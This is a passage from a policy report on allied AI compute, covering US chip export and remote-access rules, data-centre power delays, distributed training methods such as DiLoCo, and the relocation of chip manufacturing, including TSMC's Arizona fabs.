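That is 1.5% of the 50,000 in the Dublin example. The two rentals Carnegie described, Tencent's in Japan and INF Tech's in Indonesia, are far above the new threshold. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The bureau will judge applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, so Tencent could still rent American chips to recommend videos.

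The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads as a unit. Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider whether regulators might add their sites together. As a side effect, pooling can push allied data centres over the threshold. Two that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese companies would exceed it only if they were linked.

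### A Japanese cluster under American law

In July 2026, Nvidia and the new Japanese company Noetra announced a 140-megawatt data centre with 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips in 382 racks, which *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) describes as state-backed. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and dozens of other companies are helping to set up and run Noetra. Noetra is to build a homegrown foundation model for robots, and the government has allocated it 387.3 billion yen (2.4 billion dollars) up to March 2027, according to *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026). *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* (Hsiao, 2026) presents the project as part of Japan's push for sovereign AI.

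A Rubin chip is roughly nine times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit operations, according to Nvidia's specifications. The cluster would therefore equal about 240,000 H100s, nearly five times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland through 2027. Japan needs no licence for any of the chips. Under the Oxford researchers' three counts, the cluster is Japanese by territory and ownership, and American by chip vendor.

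The American part matters as soon as Noetra wants to do anything with the chips other than use them itself. It could send some to a partner in Britain or Germany without a licence, but not to one in Singapore or Thailand. It would need permission to sell any to a Chinese company's Tokyo office. It could rent only about 85 of its chips, little more than one rack, to Chinese-headquartered customers before it needed a licence. Any later owner would have to follow the same rules, because they apply to the hardware. Building the chips into a Japanese machine would not avoid the control on data centres, which applies even when the American content is a small part of a foreign product.

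None of this interferes with training a Japanese robot model. The United States has more influence over Noetra's future purchases than over its daily work, because a cluster needs new chips every few years to stay near the frontier. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Japan's favourable terms depend on an American regulation that the Commerce Department can change quickly, as it did for Singapore. A coalition project can use Noetra's chips if Japan agrees and the United States does not object, whereas an American project using chips in Texas would not need Japan's consent.

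### Who gets served first

Even a buyer that needs no licence has to find a seller with chips to spare, and during a shortage one customer's order can delay another's. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who concluded in September 2025 that every advanced chip sold abroad is one the United States cannot use.

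Carson was supporting the GAIN AI Act, which would originally have let American buyers go ahead of everyone else, including allies. The Senate passed a narrower version in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill. According to a summary on Mondaq, companies seeking a licence to export advanced chips would have had to certify that they had offered the chips to American buyers first and had no backlog of American orders. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* says this applied to sales to "countries of concern", a group of about two dozen that includes China but not Japan or Germany.

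Even so, Brookings argued that the act would weaken the world market for American chips, and CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* said it would revive key features of the Diffusion Rule. The House version of the defence bill left the act out. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported in December that the final version would too.

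The idea survived in the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a regulation the bureau issued in January 2026 that opened a route for selling Nvidia's H200, an older chip, to China. To get approval, sellers may not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users, and their shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American users receive. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, described these conditions as the act's core principles. The conditions protect only buyers in the United States, so if an order for China delayed a delivery to Japan, the Japanese customer would have no claim under them.

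Banks's successor bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, covers sales to countries of concern. It would bar exports to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the new defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, but Congress had not yet passed the package. Such a ban might help allies by removing Chinese buyers from the queue for the best chips.

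No American law now gives American buyers priority over Japanese or German ones, but the market may have much the same effect. Chipmakers do not publish how they ration scarce chips, so outsiders can only infer it from who ends up with them. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, which is equally consistent with chipmakers favouring their largest and most reliable customers and with allies having ordered less. The example of Noetra suggests that an ally with public money and a willing group of companies can get a large order accepted, though an announcement does not guarantee delivery.

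### What the controls prevent and what they cost

The case for the controls starts with the large number of chips diverted to China. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China through 2025 add up to almost three times the planned size of Noetra. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that the Chinese company Megaspeed made $12 billion worth of deals with Nvidia, and that some of those chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed has been building a large data centre in Malaysia. If a coalition shared chips freely, smugglers could obtain them through the member with the weakest enforcement.

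Renting advanced chips remotely did not require smuggling them. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule that aims to treat remote access more like physical shipments. According to the rule, advanced models trained on remotely accessed chips could support weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as the end of a loophole that China had used for years.

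The evidence supports the control on data centres better than the list of five countries. Tencent's chips were in Japan, which is not on any list, so only a control based on who the customer is could have covered them. The best-documented suspicions about physical diversion concern South-East Asia, especially Malaysia. Those suspicions do little to explain why Brazil is on the list, or why a Singaporean bank should need a licence for chips that an American bank next door can install without one. The bureau would presumably answer that it can hold an American parent company to account more easily.

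The rule could do heavy economic damage to the countries on the list. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the crackdown could end South-East Asia's data centre boom. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that Singapore's government replied that the country was a trusted business hub and that it did not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' laws. It also began talks with American officials. There is no published cap like the one in the Diffusion Rule, so the damage depends on how quickly and generously the bureau grants licences. The rule has been in force for barely two weeks, too short a time to judge either.

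For close allies, the main burdens are paperwork and uncertainty. Their data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, and some will lose Chinese business. The United States also announced one set of worldwide terms, the Diffusion Rule, abandoned it four months later and replaced it after another year and a half. Such changes make planning hard because a data centre takes many years to earn back its cost. An investor in Warsaw who took the rule seriously in early 2025 would have built too little, or built in Germany. Under the law of December 2026, though, licensing does very little to reduce the compute available to a coalition of the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada, Australia and most of the EU, because chips can move among them without a licence as long as China doesn't get to use them.

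## Can data centres in different countries work together?

Close allies can ship chips to each other without a licence, but a data centre to run them needs land, electricity and a grid connection where it is built. Neighbouring countries trade some electricity over shared lines, but a data centre in Japan can't draw on a surplus in Finland. Using that surplus requires either bringing chips to Finland or giving Finnish data centres part of a job that is also running elsewhere.

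### The price of waiting for power

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates what a data centre is worth to its owner in ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The study models the same hypothetical data centre in each country, with 100 megawatts of power and Nvidia's GB200 chips. The estimates include construction costs, running costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus a value for the business at the end. Each result is the average of two cases, one where the operator waits for a grid connection and one where it runs gas turbines on the site until the connection arrives.

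In the United States, the data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life, and a year's delay reduces that by roughly $550 million. The site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, but a delay mostly postpones this revenue, so the loss is much smaller than if the revenue never came. Delay costs more than any other obstacle in the model. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, losing the usual state tax incentives costs $338 million, and a moderate tariff on servers costs $172 million. Construction and labour costs matter little because chips and other computing equipment, which cost about the same everywhere, make up 70% to 80% of the upfront cost.

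The ranking of these factors is more trustworthy than any single figure. In the model, the first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six $190 million, and the six after that $334 million, with no obvious economic reason for the dip. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant information is proprietary.

The study estimates the time to power for each country and separately collects reported waits for a grid connection, mostly from the International Energy Agency:

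| Country | Time to power in the model | Reported wait for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | not listed |
| United States | 24 months | 1–3 years, up to 7 in northern Virginia |
| Britain | 34 months | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 months | not listed |
| Germany | 42 months | up to 7 years |
| Japan | not modelled | more than 5 years around Tokyo |
| Netherlands | not modelled | up to 10 years |

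The waits are longer than the times to power for two reasons. Time to power is counted only from when a project has its main permits and a firm plan for its electricity. And on-site turbines, which can save a year or more, let a data centre open before its grid connection is ready. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American timelines would look more like Germany's without these turbines. Other allies can't all adopt them quickly, because GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028.

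A slow grid hurts a coalition less than it hurts the country that has it. Connecting a data centre to the grid takes 18 months longer in Germany than in the United States, and in the model a delay of that length costs an American data centre $877 million. An investor who built in Germany might lose a similar amount. But if the chips go to a country with faster connections, the coalition gets its computing on time. Some developers have reportedly turned to Belgium because of the German backlog. As in the two-country model, an input that can't move does little harm as long as the other inputs can move to it.

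Spare power in an allied country adds no computing until chips arrive and the local authorities allow construction. If Texas already has enough powered sites for every chip the factories can make, a site in Finland makes the coalition more resilient but doesn't increase its computing. The Finnish site adds computing only if chips would otherwise sit unused for lack of electricity. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now", which suggests that powered sites are scarce as well as chips.

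So far, few chips have gone to the allies. According to the study, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. In June 2026, Australia, Italy and South Korea had no large publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. The fastest country in the model, the United Arab Emirates, is neither a democracy nor a treaty ally. In the model, a prolonged war with Iran would drop it from first place to sixth.

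A 100-megawatt site is also too small to train a frontier model. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, already had more than 200 megawatts of AI computing in December 2025. An ally whose grid can supply only smaller sites can still host plenty of AI work, but it can join frontier training only if several data centres can train one model together.

### Why training usually stays in one place

To train a model on thousands of chips, engineers usually give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. In each training step, every group processes a new batch of its data and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each of the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The gradient has one number for every parameter. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy.

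Engineers call this synchronous training, because no group can start the next step until all the gradients have arrived. A single slow or broken chip can therefore hold up all the others, as a Google team points out in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

Distance also slows the exchange of gradients. Suppose the hypothetical data centre in Dublin has a twin in Osaka, each with 50,000 H100-equivalents, and the two train a trillion-parameter model together. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. If the link between the sites carries one terabit per second in each direction, they need 16 seconds to swap gradients.

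The calculation itself is much faster. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. With 16 million tokens in a batch, a step takes

6 × 10¹² × 1.6 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²⁰ operations

An H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in practice, so 100,000 of them finish the step in about 2.4 seconds. They would then be idle for 16 seconds until the gradients arrived, which is 87% of the time. Dublin alone would finish the same step in 4.8 seconds, so training would take almost four times as long with the two sites pooled this way as it would in Dublin alone.

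A larger batch would give the chips more work between exchanges, but beyond some size, adding data to a batch does little to improve the model. Many large models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This shortens the calculation without shrinking the gradient, so the chips spend a larger share of their time waiting.

A faster link would help more. At about 7 terabits per second, the exchange would take no longer than the calculation, and the newest transatlantic cables carry several hundred. Distance hardly matters, because a signal could travel from Dublin to Osaka along a direct fibre in about a twentieth of a second. Synchronous training across sites therefore depends mainly on money and on who controls the network. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, but it owned the data centres and ran the network between them.

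### Exchanging updates less often

Sites can also use a slower link if they communicate less. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes it as a way to train on "islands" of poorly connected computers.

All sites start with the same parameters, θ_old. Each then trains alone on its own part of the data for H steps and ends up with slightly different parameters, θ_m for site number m. Only then do the sites communicate. With M sites, they average how far each has moved:

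Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

A second optimisation procedure treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared parameters. It uses momentum, so each update partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. In the DiLoCo experiments, this gave much better models than plain averaging. Every site then copies the updated parameters and starts again. The sites exchange data once every H steps instead of at every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H.

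A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, also avoids the burst of traffic at the end of each round. It divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips go on calculating. In its 2026 experiments, the Google team used 24 fragments and synchronised each one every 24 steps, so one fragment crossed the network at every step. With the same settings, the link between Dublin and Osaka would no longer be a problem:

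| Method | Each site sends | Time on the link | Calculation between exchanges | Time chips stand idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 2 TB every step | 16 s | 2.4 s | 87% |
| DiLoCo, H = 24 | 2 TB every 24 steps | 16 s | 58 s | 22% |
| Streaming, 24 fragments | 83 GB every step | 0.7 s | 2.4 s | close to none |

The table includes only the time lost to the network. The copies of the model also diverge between exchanges, so the combined model could be worse than one trained on the same chips in a single place. Measuring any such loss in quality requires experiments.

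### What distributed runs have achieved

The Google team's own method, Decoupled DiLoCo, lets every site train at its own speed. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. The team used eight groups of chips to train a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It averaged 69.8 on seven text tests and 58.8 on tests with images, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for a model trained the ordinary way. Decoupled DiLoCo needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The two methods also gave similar results for models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

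The method also worked on a mixture of two types of Google's TPU chips, which is important because allies rarely own identical chips. The slowest group of chips ran 18% slower than the fastest. But the method needed careful tuning, and the average score on image tests fell from about 37 to 26 when the central program did not briefly wait for slower groups.

Allies in different time zones might lend each other chips that are idle at night. In an experiment imitating this, a small training run used up to four times its normal computing power for part of the time, which cut the training time by 38%. Ordinary training with the same extra chips saved only 20%. The 38% saving is almost exactly what one would calculate by assuming that the added chips lose no time to communication, so training over a real link between continents might well save less.

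The team also simulated breakdowns in a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. With the same design, a coalition's training run could continue at the remaining sites if one ally's site broke down or its government withdrew.

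Others have trained models across real borders. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. The chips were busy 83% of the time, compared with 96% when all the machines were in the United States. The largest such model may be Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. A decentralised project trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens in 2026, over ordinary internet connections. At six operations per parameter for each token, the training took about 5 × 10²³ operations.

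Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. Covenant-72B therefore used about a fortieth as much computing as GPT-4 and a thousandth as much as Grok 4. At small scale, training across distant sites seems to lose roughly a sixth of the chips' time or less. Nobody has publicly shown how much is lost at frontier scale.

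The Google team reports that its method performs better relative to ordinary training as models grow, but other researchers are still working on its weaknesses. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* lets sites synchronise only approximately, which reduces waiting but can make training less stable. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* looks for ways to stop the sites' updates from interfering with each other when combined. Both papers date from summer 2026, so the method was still unfinished then, at least outside the leading companies.

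Even a perfect method for training across borders would leave a political problem. Each site in a DiLoCo run holds a complete copy of the model, so every country that hosts part of a frontier run has the weights. A thief needs to break into only one site to steal them, so each country depends on the security of all the others. An American company might refuse to train with an ally for this reason, even if the network cost nothing.

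### Work that splits more easily

Most other AI work doesn't need two data centres to act as one. When people use a finished model, which engineers call inference, each request goes to one site that has a copy of the weights. A thousand-word reply is about 6 kilobytes, roughly 300 million times smaller than the gradient in the example. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies of it. Allies can run inference wherever they have power. Sending a request to another continent adds a fraction of a second, which matters for controlling a robot but hardly for reading a chatbot's answer.

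Research experiments are also easy to split across sites, because a lab typically runs many small ones at the same time. Each fits into a single site, and only the code and results have to move between them. The exceptions are near-frontier experiments, which need a site almost as large as the final run does.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores, lies in between. The attempts are a form of inference, so distant sites can run them and send back text and scores. The sites need updated weights from time to time, but a 16-second transfer every ten minutes would take up less than 3% of their chips' time, even if the chips stopped to wait for it.

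Much of the world's AI compute is already in smaller sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026. Together they represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. An ally without a very large site is excluded from some frontier training, but it can still do many of the jobs that companies run at smaller sites.

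### Who may use Europe's public supercomputers

Private companies decide whom to serve, but governments could open their own supercomputers to allies by agreement. Europe's most powerful public machine, JUPITER in Germany, has 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100, while the sites in Epoch AI's count average about 200,000. If JUPITER did nothing else, it could repeat GPT-4's training in about 24 days, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than a year and a half.

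No project is likely to get the whole machine for that long. JUPITER is part of the EuroHPC network, through which the EU and European governments jointly buy supercomputers and divide the time on each in proportion to what they paid. EuroHPC paid for half of JUPITER and allocates about half of its time, and German institutions allocate the rest. Researchers and companies apply to EuroHPC for time through competitive calls, and generally have to be based in the EU or in a country associated with its research or digital programmes, which excludes the United States.

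*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* argues that Europe and other mid-sized economies could combine such machines to train frontier models. It mentions a project in which the French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are working on training across national centres, with each centre keeping control of its own data and machines. But the essay's total also includes five planned EU "gigafactories" with over 100,000 chips each by 2027. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, construction had not begun on any of them by June 2026, more than a year after the EU announced them.

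### Access to the Genesis Mission

The American counterpart is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. The order covers research agreements with outside partners at length, but has only one sentence on international collaboration, which officials are to seek "to the extent appropriate".

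The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists the first partners. In March, Sofi (2026) objected in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* that all of them were American. Australia, Britain and the United States plan to develop military AI and quantum technology together through AUKUS, their defence partnership, but Britain and Australia had no comparable way to use the Genesis computers. Sofi argued that they would have to build their own, rent from cloud companies under special security arrangements, or negotiate each use separately, and that separate national models would duplicate effort. Sofi calls on Congress to require the department to offer AUKUS partners the same kind of research agreement.

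Sofi may overstate how much the allies depend on these machines. He places almost all the necessary computing power in the department's laboratories, but commercial data centres have far more. Sofi is right, though, that security rules make it harder to use commercial data centres instead for secret military data. Australia and the United States don't recognise each other's security clearances, so researchers have to be vetted twice.

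New legislation may not be necessary either. The order allows research agreements with "external partners" and does not require them to be American, though they must pass vetting and comply with export controls. A later, undated list from the Department of Energy includes Germany's Siemens and Finland's Nokia, but it does not specify what either company may use.

The terms for research teams still favour Americans. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), a foreign institution can join a team applying for Genesis funding but can't lead it. If a team wants to pass funding to a foreign partner, the department also advises it to show that the partner has skills or resources that no potential American partner has.

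Japan has since obtained much better terms. In June 2026 it became the mission's first international partner, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). Eleven joint teams will be able to use both the department's high-performance computers and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. Each country plans to contribute $500 million over five years, if its legislature approves the money. The teams will work on subjects such as fusion, biotechnology and quantum science, so the agreement does not give Japan general access for training frontier models.

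In September, Britain's fusion laboratory and one at Princeton also signed a declaration of intent to explore linking their supercomputers, SUNRISE and STELLAR-AI, according to the UK Atomic Energy Authority's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026). The Department of Energy's slides on the Genesis Mission (2026) list STELLAR-AI among the computing systems. The laboratories want to train the same AI models on both machines, using data from fusion experiments in Oxfordshire and New Jersey. That would be a small example of allied data centres working together, but so far the laboratories have agreed only to explore it. Neither the Japanese nor the British arrangement covers the military AI that concerned Sofi, and neither includes Australia, which is waiting for a top-secret cloud from Amazon, due in 2027.

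## Can chip factories and their know-how be moved?

Almost every AI data centre in the coalition runs on chips from a few factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The chips can be flown to any ally overnight, but moving the ability to make them takes years, and several governments have a say in it.

### The countries behind one chip

Engineers in California and elsewhere designed Nvidia's B300, a chip from 2025. TSMC prints its circuits in Taiwan, using machines from ASML. The most advanced of these machines weigh about 180 tonnes and cost around $200 million each. ASML assembles them in the Netherlands with mirrors from the German company Zeiss and a light source from San Diego.

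TSMC prints circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, and cuts them into pieces called dies. A B300 has two large logic dies, which do the calculating, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data at high speed. TSMC then packages the chip by mounting the dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process it calls CoWoS.

| Step | Main companies | Where most of the work happens |
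|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Logic dies | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, with some in Taiwan and Japan |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |

The step that limits production has changed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers in the table took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its packaging plants, and memory became scarce instead. The four designers used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Logic was easier to get. AI chips took only about 11% of the most advanced wafers, so their designers could outbid phone and computer makers for more.

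Compute and researchers can replace each other to some extent, but an AI chip's logic and memory can't. Nvidia can't sell a B300 with only seven of its eight memory stacks. The scarcer part therefore almost entirely determines how many AI chips can be made, so a new logic factory in an allied country adds none while memory is the bottleneck.

However, where the parts are made matters little as long as they can cross borders. Taiwan combines Korean memory with its own dies, and the coalition gets as many chips as it would if one country made everything. Losses begin when something interrupts that trade or when an ally wants its own factory.

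### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC has tried to move its most valuable capacity on a large scale only once, to Arizona. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres. The length is no longer an actual measurement, but smaller numbers mean newer processes.

| | First Arizona factory | Second Arizona factory |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2020 | December 2022 |
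| Production originally planned for | 2024 | 2026 |
| Later estimate | 2025 | 2027 or 2028 |
| Actual or current date | Last quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Process | 4-nanometre | 3-nanometre |
| Same process in Taiwan since | 2022 | End of 2022 |

The first factory is known for its delays. In 2023 TSMC postponed production to 2025 because it could not find enough people skilled in installing the equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan, who needed American visas. But volume production began in the last weeks of the year originally planned. The second factory is running later. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports from TSMC's October earnings call that the building is finished and that TSMC is installing the machines and has brought production forward to the third quarter of 2027.

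Both projects therefore take roughly four and a half years or more from announcement to production. On the same call, TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, which is to start production in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months after the announcement. The comparison somewhat overstates Taiwan's advantage, because a company can announce a factory at any stage of its preparations, but the timing of announcements alone cannot explain a gap of almost three years. In Tainan, TSMC can build next to its existing factories, suppliers and staff.

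TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, shows that a move abroad can go faster. TSMC announced it in late 2021 and started production in December 2024, about three years later. But that factory uses much older processes and makes chips for cameras and cars.

TSMC's know-how did reach Arizona. In 2024 the head of its American business said that the yield there, the share of usable chips on each wafer, was about four percentage points higher than in comparable factories in Taiwan. Most of the time goes into building the plant and training a workforce. The know-how stays inside the company, however. TSMC has been discussing Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, as a source of extra capacity, and TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that various arrangements were possible but that TSMC had to run the plant. TSMC's Arizona factory is on American territory but belongs to a Taiwanese company,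 so it has two nationalities, like the Dublin data centre.

### How much has moved, and at what cost

TSMC originally planned to process 20,000 wafers a month at its first Arizona factory. That would have been a little over 1% of the company's total capacity in 2024, which was about 17 million wafers a year across all generations. But TSMC said in 2025 that Arizona would have about 30% of its most advanced capacity (2-nanometre and newer processes) once all the planned factories were running.

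The current building programme fits that figure. Wallstreetcn reports that TSMC plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six overseas. If all the plants were the same size, 28% to 32% of the new capacity would be abroad. TSMC is also considering Texas. It plans to break ground on the fifth phase of its Arizona site on 4 December 2026, as part of a $100 billion commitment it made in July, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026).

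Even so, the Arizona site could not finish an AI chip. When Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The American company Amkor is building a packaging plant nearby, but does not plan to start production until early 2028. TSMC also intends to package chips in Arizona. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometre process, which Arizona will not offer before the second half of 2027. Noetra, the Japanese company with 27,500 Rubin chips on order, therefore almost certainly depends on factories in Taiwan.

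The extra cost is modest. In July 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said chips from TSMC's Arizona factory cost between 5% and 20% more. TSMC has said that its overseas factories will lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first, and by three to four later. EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026) also predicts that new capacity will reduce margins. TSMC can afford this, since its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026.

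For an AI chip the premium shrinks further, because logic is a small part of the cost. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two thirds of what the four American designers spent on components, in Epoch AI's estimate. If the logic dies account for at most the remaining third, a premium of 20% on them raises the cost of components by

0.20 × ⅓ ≈ 6.7%

at the very most. For a coalition, the price of making chips in Arizona is a much smaller problem than the years it takes to get started.

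### What the holders of the technology allow

Taiwan's government has long expected its chipmakers to keep their newest process at home. In 2025, parliament amended the Industrial Innovation Act to give the government more control over large overseas investments. That November, officials described the limit as "N-2", meaning that plants abroad should be at least two generations behind those in Taiwan. The earlier limit was one generation.

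This rule may not have slowed anything. When 4-nanometre production began in Arizona, Taiwan's newest process in volume production was 3-nanometre, one generation ahead. The second Arizona factory will start making 3-nanometre chips in 2027. Taiwan has made 2-nanometre chips since late 2025, so the gap will again be one generation, unless officials count A16, an improved version of the 2-nanometre process, as a separate generation. By 2028, when TSMC plans volume production of its A14 process, Arizona's 3-nanometre factory will be at least two generations behind. Even without a law, TSMC would probably start each new process in Taiwan, because its main research centre is there and new processes need constant attention from the engineers who developed them. The rule would constrain TSMC if an American government demanded the newest process immediately.

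Taiwan may also tighten its rules on exporting finished chips. In June 2026 it was considering criminal penalties for exporting AI chips to China, according to *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China* (James, 2026). This would bring Taiwanese law closer to America's and hardly affect trade among allies.

South Korea controls exports of know-how on its list of "national core technologies", which includes the design and manufacture of advanced memory. If a company developed such a technology with public research money, it needs the industry minister's approval to export it. Otherwise it must report the export in advance, and the minister can stop it on national security grounds. The law applies to transfers to every country, including the United States. It covers the knowledge needed to make HBM, but companies export the memory stacks themselves every day as ordinary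 goods.

So far, Korean companies have moved only part of the work. SK Hynix is building a $3.9 billion plant in Indiana to package HBM from 2028, but it plans to keep making the memory dies in South Korea. The law may be one reason, but SK Hynix also saves time and money by expanding where it already has factories. Its customers seem content for it to expand in South Korea. Epoch AI mentions reports that large customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the ASML machines in them.

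The Netherlands requires a licence to export ASML's advanced lithography machines outside the EU, and extended the requirement to some older models in 2024. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, with a simpler procedure for about 40 friendly destinations, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Both governments designed these equipment controls with China in mind, and allied chipmakers still receive the machines.

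The number of machines limits allies more than the licences do. ASML sold fewer than 50 of its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, in each of 2024 and 2025. A machine that goes to Arizona can't go to Tainan or South Korea. Subsidies that attract a factory to one ally may therefore change only where the coalition makes its chips, unless they also lead ASML and its suppliers to expand.

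### What the buyers demand

The United States has used both money and tariffs to attract factories. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. In return, TSMC agreed to build a third Arizona factory for 2-nanometre and A16 chips by the end of the decade. Companies that take such grants cannot significantly expand their advanced production in China for ten years. Under the law as amended in July 2025, a tax credit also covers 35% of the cost of factories and their equipment if companies begin construction by the end of 2026. That deadline may help explain why TSMC planned to break ground on another phase in the first week of December.

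Other allies attach conditions to their subsidies that matter more to a coalition. Japan requires the chipmakers it subsidises to keep producing for at least ten years and to increase output when supply is tight. The EU's Chips Act allows the European Commission to make certain subsidised factories put urgent European orders first during a shortage. TSMC accepted this condition for its Dresden factory, which Germany is subsidising with €5 billion. The factory can serve any ally in normal times, but European customers might be entitled to go first in a shortage, when the coalition would most want to share.

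The tariffs rest on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In January 2026 President Trump used it to impose a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips. He exempted chips for American data centres, start-ups, research and several other uses, so the tariff fell mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries, such as the H200s meant for China. But his proclamation raised the possibility of much broader tariffs, with relief for companies that invest in American production.

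The trade terms the United States and Taiwan agreed to that same month show what this relief might look like. Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government was to support another $250 billion in credit. A Taiwanese chipmaker building an American factory may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying Section 232 tariffs. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

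Suppose a company plans a factory for 100,000 wafers a month. During construction it can bring in the equivalent of 250,000 a month free of these tariffs, and afterwards 150,000. If its American customers want 250,000 in total, the finished factory and the allowance cover the demand exactly, and the American share is

100,000 ÷ (100,000 + 150,000) = 40%

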